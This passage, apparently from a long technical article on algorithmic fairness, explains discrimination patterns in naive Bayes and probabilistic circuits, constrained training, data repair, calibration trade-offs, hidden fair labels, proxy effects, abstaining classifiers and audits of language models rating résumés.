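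Ajarra and Basu also consider a model owner who falsifies answers to hide a gap. A robust version of their method queries the model on several similar sets of people and takes the most common answer. When the owner attacked answers with a probability of 40%, the robust version's error on a linear COMPAS model rose from 0.019 to 0.021, while reconstruction's error rose from 0 to 0.074. The defence assumes that similar queries usually have the same true answer.

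The method is better suited to auditing a few groups than to searching for discrimination patterns. A search would need a separate set of comparisons for each context, and a classifier that accepts only complete records still could not make direct predictions for partial ones.

### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if a user describes a person and asks for a rating or a yes-or-no answer. Unlike most classifiers, it accepts partial records, because an auditor can leave a fact out of the prompt. An auditor might therefore try to get P(d | y) by deleting the person's race and sex.

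The evidence is against reading a model's rating of a résumé without a name as an average over groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared language models' ratings of résumés from six combinations of race and sex with their ratings of the same kinds of résumé without a name. One model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified résumé lower for all six groups than when it had no name. An average could not be higher than all six ratings unless groups outside the audit scored much higher. The model seems to use a missing name as information, as the insurer in an earlier section does with a customer's refusal to share data.

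Five of these six differences were significant at 0.0028, the level set by a Bonferroni correction. All six had effect sizes (Cohen's d) above 1.1. Effect sizes across the whole audit ranged from about 0.2 to more than 2 and varied by model, type of résumé and group. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical variation within each group. Language models often give nearly the same rating each time, so d can be large even when the discrimination score is small. For example, if repeated ratings vary by only one point on a 100-point scale, a two-point difference can produce a d of 2.

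An auditor can calculate the average that the definition requires. Suppose a model approves 40% of résumés from one group, 60% from another, and 70% of those without a name. If the two groups are equally common among people with such résumés, the correct reference is 50%, and the scores are −0.1 and +0.1. Comparing the groups with the nameless résumés would give −0.3 and −0.1, making the favoured group look disadvantaged. The group shares have to come from data about applicants, because the prompts don't contain them.

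Direct comparisons between groups avoid the blank. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to compare Black and white applicants, and 48,048 pairs, half for each race, to compare men and women. It measured the difference in the share of positive answers. If a model treats the two members of a pair differently in 10% of cases, pairing gives the racial gap a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, less than half of what two separate samples of that size would give. But this design measures only the gap between two groups, so an auditor still needs the groups' relative sizes to convert it into a discrimination score.

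Audits of combined attributes do not always find an effect beyond the sum of the separate ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied how models scored fictional people in response to recruitment language that excludes some groups in coded terms. Black personas consistently scored lowest, and the effect of the race label ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 points. Differences between men and women of the same race were at most 0.16 points. The paper found no evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p ≥ 0.21). It notes an apparent tension with two other audits and suggests that gender may have had little effect because the language focused so heavily on race.

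These results may not carry over to another prompt, because a language model's score depends on the prompt as well as the model. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a 2026 paper on audits of language-model decisions, describes the effects of the audit instrument as comparable to demographic bias.

### Does a fitted model describe the population?

An auditor who has only data could avoid many of these problems by fitting a naive Bayes model or a probabilistic circuit and running an exact search for patterns in it. The scores would describe the fitted model without sampling error, but they would describe the population, or another classifier's decisions, only if the model fits them.

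The invented loan table is an extreme case. Women make up 29.4% of the approved applicants and 29.4% of the refused, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of group B. A naive Bayes model fitted to the table therefore gives every applicant a probability of 0.6, and an exact search would prove that the model has no discrimination patterns at any threshold. That result would be correct for future decisions the bank made with the model, but it would not show that only 20% of the women in group B got a loan in the bank's past decisions.

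A poorly fitting model can also create patterns. In the earlier postcode example, the lender considers only the district. Most of the first ethnic group lives in the district with the higher approval rate, so approved applicants are more likely to belong to that group. Naive Bayes would therefore count ethnicity as evidence in addition to the postcode. For someone in the second group from that district, it would lower the probability of approval from 0.80 to 0.58, giving the model a score of −0.22 when the lender's true score is zero.

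A more flexible model can represent both tables correctly, but it needs enough people with each combination of features to learn from. A simple model gives steadier estimates for small groups because it also uses data from larger ones, but those estimates are wrong when the small group differs from them.

Zhang and Neill's scan can show where a model fits badly. Among the 202 women with misdemeanour charges, the model's prediction was 17 points too high, an error larger than most thresholds researchers use for discrimination patterns. If an exact search reported a pattern in such a subgroup, an auditor would have reason to doubt that the pattern held in the population.

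An auditor can check an individual pattern by comparing the model's two probabilities with the rates among people held out from training. This works for the COMPAS pattern that covers about 1,600 people, because the margin of error on the subgroup's rate is at most 0.025. The highest-scoring pattern matches only about ten people, so the margin could be as large as 0.3, and an auditor could hardly use the data to confirm or refute the model's score of 0.42.

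## Can a classifier be trained to have no discrimination patterns, and at what cost?

Training can remove every discrimination pattern from a naive Bayes model. Choi and colleagues did this for the COMPAS, Adult and German credit datasets at a threshold of 0.1, and their models fitted the data only slightly worse on two of the three. It is less clear whether the new predictions are better for the people they concern, because removing a pattern sometimes means giving a wrong probability.

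### Training with constraints

Ordinary training chooses the probabilities that make the recorded data as likely as possible. For naive Bayes, this only requires counting. If 80% of approved applicants have a steady job, the model sets P(steady job | d) to 0.8. Choi and colleagues keep this aim but also require that each known pattern's absolute score in the new model not exceed δ.

They write the condition with two ratios. The first, r_x, is P(x | not d) / P(x | d), the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The second, r_y, is the odds against the favourable decision in context y. The two probabilities in the discrimination score are then 1/(1 + r_x r_y) and 1/(1 + r_y), and clearing the fractions gives two inequalities:

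((1 − δ)/δ) r_x r_y − ((1 + δ)/δ) r_y − r_x r_y² ≤ 1

((1 − δ)/δ) r_y − ((1 + δ)/δ) r_x r_y − r_x r_y² ≤ 1

The first inequality limits disadvantage and the second limits favouritism. For (not-x, y1) in the three-feature example, r_x is 2.5 and r_y is 0.571. At δ = 0.2, the left side of the first inequality is 5.71 − 3.43 − 0.82 = 1.47, so the pair violates that inequality.

German credit has 23.4 billion candidates, so nobody could write down a constraint for each. The method adds them as it needs them:

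1. Train the model under the constraints collected so far. At first there are none.
2. Run the exact search on the new model to find its top k patterns, ranked by discrimination score or divergence score.
3. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, add a constraint for each one and return to step 1.

A few constraints can remove many patterns, because in naive Bayes a sensitive value has the same likelihood ratio in every context. The three-feature example has nine patterns at δ = 0.1. Suppose we constrain only the worst one, (not-x, y1), and do so by raising P(not-x | d) from 0.2 to 0.331. The likelihood ratio of not-x rises from 0.4 to 0.66, which shrinks its score in all nine contexts. The scores of x also shrink, since P(x | d) has to fall. No score above 0.1 remains, so this one constraint removes all nine patterns.

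On COMPAS, three constraints removed all 2,695 discrimination patterns at a threshold of 0.1. The other two datasets needed between a few dozen and a few thousand constraints. Stricter thresholds tended to take more rounds, and neither way of ranking patterns was consistently faster.

The solver in step 1 guarantees only a local optimum. No small change to the probabilities would improve the fit without breaking a constraint, but a very different set of probabilities might fit better. This is because the inequalities contain negative terms. If every term were positive, taking logarithms would make the problem convex, and any local optimum would also be the best solution overall. With negative terms, there may be several local optima, and the solver can stop at one that isn't the best.

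This affects the fit but not the fairness, because the final search rules out every candidate. It also means the best δ-fair model may fit somewhat better than the one Choi and colleagues found.

### How much worse is the fit?

Choi and colleagues compared their δ-fair models with an unconstrained model and with one that makes the sensitive features independent of the decision, so all its scores are zero. The table gives log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

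| Dataset | Unconstrained | δ-fair (δ = 0.1) | Independent | δ-fair loss as a share of the independent model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −207,055 | −207,395 | −208,639 | 21% |
| Adult | −226,375 | −228,763 | −232,180 | 41% |
| German credit | −12,630 | −12,635 | −12,649 | 26% |

They describe the δ-fair models as much closer to the unconstrained ones than to the independent ones. That is reasonable for COMPAS and German credit but overstates the closeness for Adult. If the log-likelihoods use natural logarithms, the constraints lower the typical probability that the model gives to a person's record by about 7% on Adult and by less than 1% on the other two.

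The log-likelihood covers the features as well as the decision, so it doesn't isolate the effect on predictions. To measure that effect, Choi and colleagues tested accuracy on records held out from training. They also tested a method that aims only at statistical parity, and an ordinary naive Bayes model trained on repaired data, which the next part explains. The last column is the accuracy of always predicting the larger class, based on the class shares that Antonucci and colleagues report.

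| Dataset | Unconstrained | Parity method | Repaired data | δ-fair | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.879 | unknown |
| Adult | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.325 | 0.827 | 0.76 |
| German credit | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.688 | 0.696 | 0.70 |

The δ-fair model was the most accurate of the three fair methods on every dataset, and it was more accurate than the unconstrained model on two. Choi and colleagues conclude that removing discrimination patterns does not necessarily make predictions worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

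On the German credit dataset, no method was more accurate than predicting that everyone will repay, so the unconstrained model had little accuracy to lose when fairness constraints were added. The δ-fair model was more accurate than the unconstrained one by 0.006, or six people out of 1,000, which is less than the standard error of each accuracy (about 0.014).

On Adult, the parity method only matched the accuracy of the constant guess, but the δ-fair model was much more accurate. It classified about 520 more people correctly than the unconstrained model, a gain of 0.016 that is too large to put down to chance. The gain probably arose because naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence twice. Adult records both sex and relationship status, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so weakening the sensitive features would reduce the double counting. If that explains the gain, accuracy rose because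 the unconstrained model was poor. The Bayesian networks of Antonucci and colleagues, which had no fairness constraints, classified about 84% of a larger version of Adult correctly, slightly more than the δ-fair model.

The COMPAS result is hard to judge without knowing what share of the records each class makes up. In two other versions of the data that Antonucci and colleagues used, the larger class makes up 55% and 84% of the records, so an accuracy of 0.879 could be well above or only slightly above what a classifier would get by always predicting the larger class. All the accuracy figures are for complete records, and the experiment did not measure accuracy on partial records, which the definition was designed for.

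### Is it enough to repair the data?

Instead of constraining the model, an analyst could clean the data and then train in the usual way. A repair method that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015 alters the non-sensitive features so that they reveal less about the sensitive ones. A setting called λ controls the strength of the repair, up to 1 for a complete repair. Choi and colleagues trained naive Bayes models on the repaired data, and Selvam and colleagues trained probabilistic circuits:

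| Repair λ | Naive Bayes patterns (δ = 0.1): COMPAS | Adult | German credit | COMPAS circuit: patterns (δ = 0.05) | Highest score | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,695 | over 1 million | over 1 million | 3,866 | 0.372 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 2,504 | over 1 million | over 1 million | 1,320 | 0.208 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 2,471 | 661 | 3 | 488 | 0.112 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 2,470 | 652 | 2 | 659 | 0.225 | 0.019 |
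| 0.99 | 3,069 | 605 | 0 | 894 | 0.176 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 578 | 0.123 | 0.022 |

On COMPAS, repair hardly helped naive Bayes unless it was complete, and at λ = 0.99 the model had more patterns than before. The score in naive Bayes depends on the sensitive value's likelihood ratio and on the probability of the favourable decision in the context. Altering the other features changes that probability but not the likelihood ratio, which helps explain the result.

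The complete repair removed the COMPAS pattern for married people over 30. That pattern has an empty context, so its score depends only on the decision and the sensitive features, and changing the other features could not have removed it. The complete repair must therefore have altered the sensitive features or the decisions as well. On Adult, it also reduced accuracy to 0.325, so reversing every prediction would have given a more accurate classifier.

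The circuits nearly satisfied statistical parity from λ = 0.9 onwards, but they still had hundreds of patterns, with scores up to 0.225. Even the complete repair left 578 patterns. The repair treats features one at a time, so it probably leaves combinations of features that still identify a group, and circuits can learn from combinations that naive Bayes ignores. The number of patterns rises and falls as the repair gets stronger. An analyst who has repaired the data therefore still has to search the trained model for patterns.

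### When the groups really differ

A model is calibrated for a group if its probabilities match the group's actual outcome rates. If it gives some members a 40% chance of repaying a loan, 40% of them should repay. Calibration conflicts with δ-fairness whenever a subgroup's true rate differs from the rate for its context by more than δ.

Suppose that d in the three-feature example means "will repay" and that the example's probabilities are the true rates. In context y1, 41% of people without x repay, compared with 74% of people with x and 64% overall. A model could keep the overall figure of 64% but predict 54% for people without x and 68% for people with x. It would then be δ-fair in this context at a threshold of 0.1, but its predictions would be too high for people without x and too low for people with x.

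If the true score has an absolute value s greater than δ, and the model has no discrimination patterns, the errors in its probabilities for the subgroup and the context must add up to at least s − δ. In the example, s − δ is 0.125, so at least one of the two probabilities is off by six percentage points or more.

The conflict concerns calibration within groups. A model that gives everyone in context y1 a 64% probability of repaying has a score of zero in that context and is correct on average, since 64% of them repay. But that probability is 22 percentage points too high for people with not-x and 10 points too low for the rest.

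Such errors can harm the group that the constraint is supposed to protect. A lender who expects 54 of every 100 applicants with not-x and y1 to repay will see only 41 do so. The 13 additional people who default will have it on their record and may find it harder to borrow again. In medicine, if a disease is more common in one ethnic group and d means an offer of screening, a constraint that keeps the groups' probabilities close could deny screening to people who need it.

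A counterargument is that the "true rates" may be wrong, because they come from recorded labels, and a label is sometimes only a stand-in for what matters. COMPAS, for example, records re-arrest, which depends on policing. If the label is a past decision, such as whether a manager hired someone, a model that matches it closely also reproduces the manager's prejudices. The case for calibration is stronger with the German credit data, which records repayment, although only for people the bank had lent to.

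### Treating the fair label as hidden

Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, allow for biased labels in their model. They assume that each person has a hidden fair label, which is independent of the sensitive attribute. The recorded label is a distorted copy of it, and the amount of distortion may depend on the person's group. The model predicts the hidden label.

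In an invented example, half of the men and half of the women at a firm do good work. Managers record good work for 90% of the men who do it but only 60% of the women who do it, and they also record it for 10% of the men and women who don't. The records therefore show good work for 50% of the men and 35% of the women. An ordinary model would learn this 15-point gap as a real difference between men's and women's work, while a hidden-label model attributes it to how the managers record work.

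Nobody observes the hidden label, so learning about it requires the further assumption that the recorded label is independent of the other features given the hidden label and the sensitive attribute. Without this assumption, many different hidden labels would fit the data equally well, including one unrelated to any feature.

The method can always fit the data at least as well as forcing the recorded label to be independent of the sensitive attribute, because the hidden label could equal the recorded one. It fits strictly better if the recorded labels violate parity. In a test on artificial data with known bias, the method recovered the fair labels. It also modelled real data better than existing methods, with competitive accuracy.

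But the method assumes that the groups are equal, and the artificial data was designed to satisfy that assumption. If one group actually repays less often, perhaps because its members earn less, the method will still treat the difference as an error in the labels, and the data cannot be used to correct this mistake.

A hidden-label model can also have discrimination patterns, because it guarantees parity only for whole groups. Suppose the firm in the example, which has equal numbers of men and women, uses a test that is passed by 90% of the men who do good work, 60% of the women who do, and 10% of the men and women who don't. Among those who fail, 31% of the women but only 10% of the men do good work, compared with 22% overall. The men's score is therefore −0.12, which is a pattern at a threshold of 0.1. One could defend this difference, because failing a test biased against women is weaker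 evidence about a woman's work than about a man's. A δ-fair model would have to leave out part of this correction for the test's bias.

### Deleting the sensitive attributes

The quickest way to remove every pattern is to delete the sensitive attributes, which leaves no pair (x, y) to score. In a naive Bayes model, the attributes can instead stay if their likelihood ratios are set to 1, which makes every score zero.

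Neither change stops a proxy from affecting decisions. In the earlier postcode example, deleting ethnicity from a model of the lender's decisions would leave the two groups' approval rates at 74% and 26%, but it would remove the scores that reveal the difference when the postcode is blank. Antonucci and colleagues add that leaving out sensitive features can make predictions much less accurate.

Constrained training has a similar weakness in naive Bayes. It can satisfy every constraint by bringing the likelihood ratios of the sensitive values close enough to 1, no matter how heavily the model relies on the postcode. The model then has no discrimination patterns because it treats ethnicity and postcode as unrelated once the decision is known, which is false for real applicants. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for groups hold only if the naive Bayes assumption is true.

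An example from Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck shows how a wrong assumption about the population can produce a false guarantee. In loan terms, a classifier gives men a probability of 0.8 if they have a steady job and 0.3 if they don't, and gives women 0.7 and 0.4. If half of each sex has a steady job, both sexes average 0.55 and the classifier satisfies parity. But if 70% of the men and 40% of the women have one, the average is 0.65 for men and 0.52 for women, so the classifier violates parity.

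Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, study a small hiring program that does not use ethnicity. It uses years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. In the simulated population, one ethnic group's college ranks are five places worse. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th gets the job, but the same applicant from the other group would have a college ranked 21st and would be rejected. Of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 would get a different decision if their ethnicity changed and their college rank changed to match.

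As in the postcode example, every discrimination score on complete records is zero. The researchers could count the 2,250 cases only because they knew exactly how ethnicity affects college rank. With real applicants, counting such cases would require a causal model.

### Referring suspect cases to people

Some recent systems leave the model as it is and use the patterns to decide which predictions to withhold. The abstaining classifier of Lenders and colleagues first looks for rules that link a subgroup to unfavourable predictions. If a person matches a rule, the system compares them with similar people, as described earlier. It then takes one of three actions:

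- It keeps a prediction that looks fair and confident.
- It refers a prediction to a person if it looks fair but uncertain, or unfair but confident.
- It reverses a prediction that looks both unfair and uncertain.

In a test on income data, the abstaining classifier could withhold about 20% of its predictions. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, its accuracy on the remaining cases was 0.80, compared with 0.78 with no withholding and 0.83 when the system withheld only uncertain predictions. But withholding only uncertain predictions made the model treat groups less equally. The share of high earners it wrongly classed as low earners differed by up to 0.4 between groups, with white men and black women at the extremes. The abstaining classifier reduced that range to 0.2. On criminal records from Wisconsin, it was as accurate as withholding only uncertain predictions,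 and the improvement in fairness was smaller.

The system gives reasons for each referral. In one example, it flagged two black women in management for whom the model predicted a low income. Many of the white men it compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The men it compared with the second woman had the same education and hours as she did, so a reviewer might overrule it. The benefit to the people referred depends on how real reviewers decide, which Lenders and colleagues did not test.

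Akash and colleagues built a similar safeguard called Remi. It pairs each record with a copy that has a different protected attribute, checks whether the decision changes, and trains a decision tree to recognise the records where it does. The tree's branches become rules, called fairness invariants, and the system withholds a decision from anyone who matches one. For a simple program that predicts reoffending, a single rule covered all 206 people whose result depended on their sex. They were all aged 20 or under and had at most three prior offences.

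The rules eliminated every known violation in four of six such programs. In the hiring program, they reduced known violations from 2,250 to 2, but they also withheld decisions from 2,670 applicants whose ethnicity made no difference. In the sixth program, 1,338 of 3,286 violations remained.

The results for neural networks need more care. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to 70%, while some of its individual results are close to 95%. These percentages depend heavily on how many violations the search tool found to begin with. The table shows one network trained on Adult:

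| Search tool | Violations found | Left after adding the rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 4,111 | 43% |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 4,234 | 84% |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 4,294 | 89% |

About the same number of violations remained each time, so a larger percentage did not mean a fairer result. Retraining the network on the violations that Themis found increased the number of violations to 7,571.

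Akash and colleagues caution that the rules cover only the kinds of violation the search found and do not prove that a model is fair. Withholding a decision from some people also treats them differently. Under the rule for the reoffending program, every young defendant with a short record would wait for a human decision, while the others would get an immediate one.
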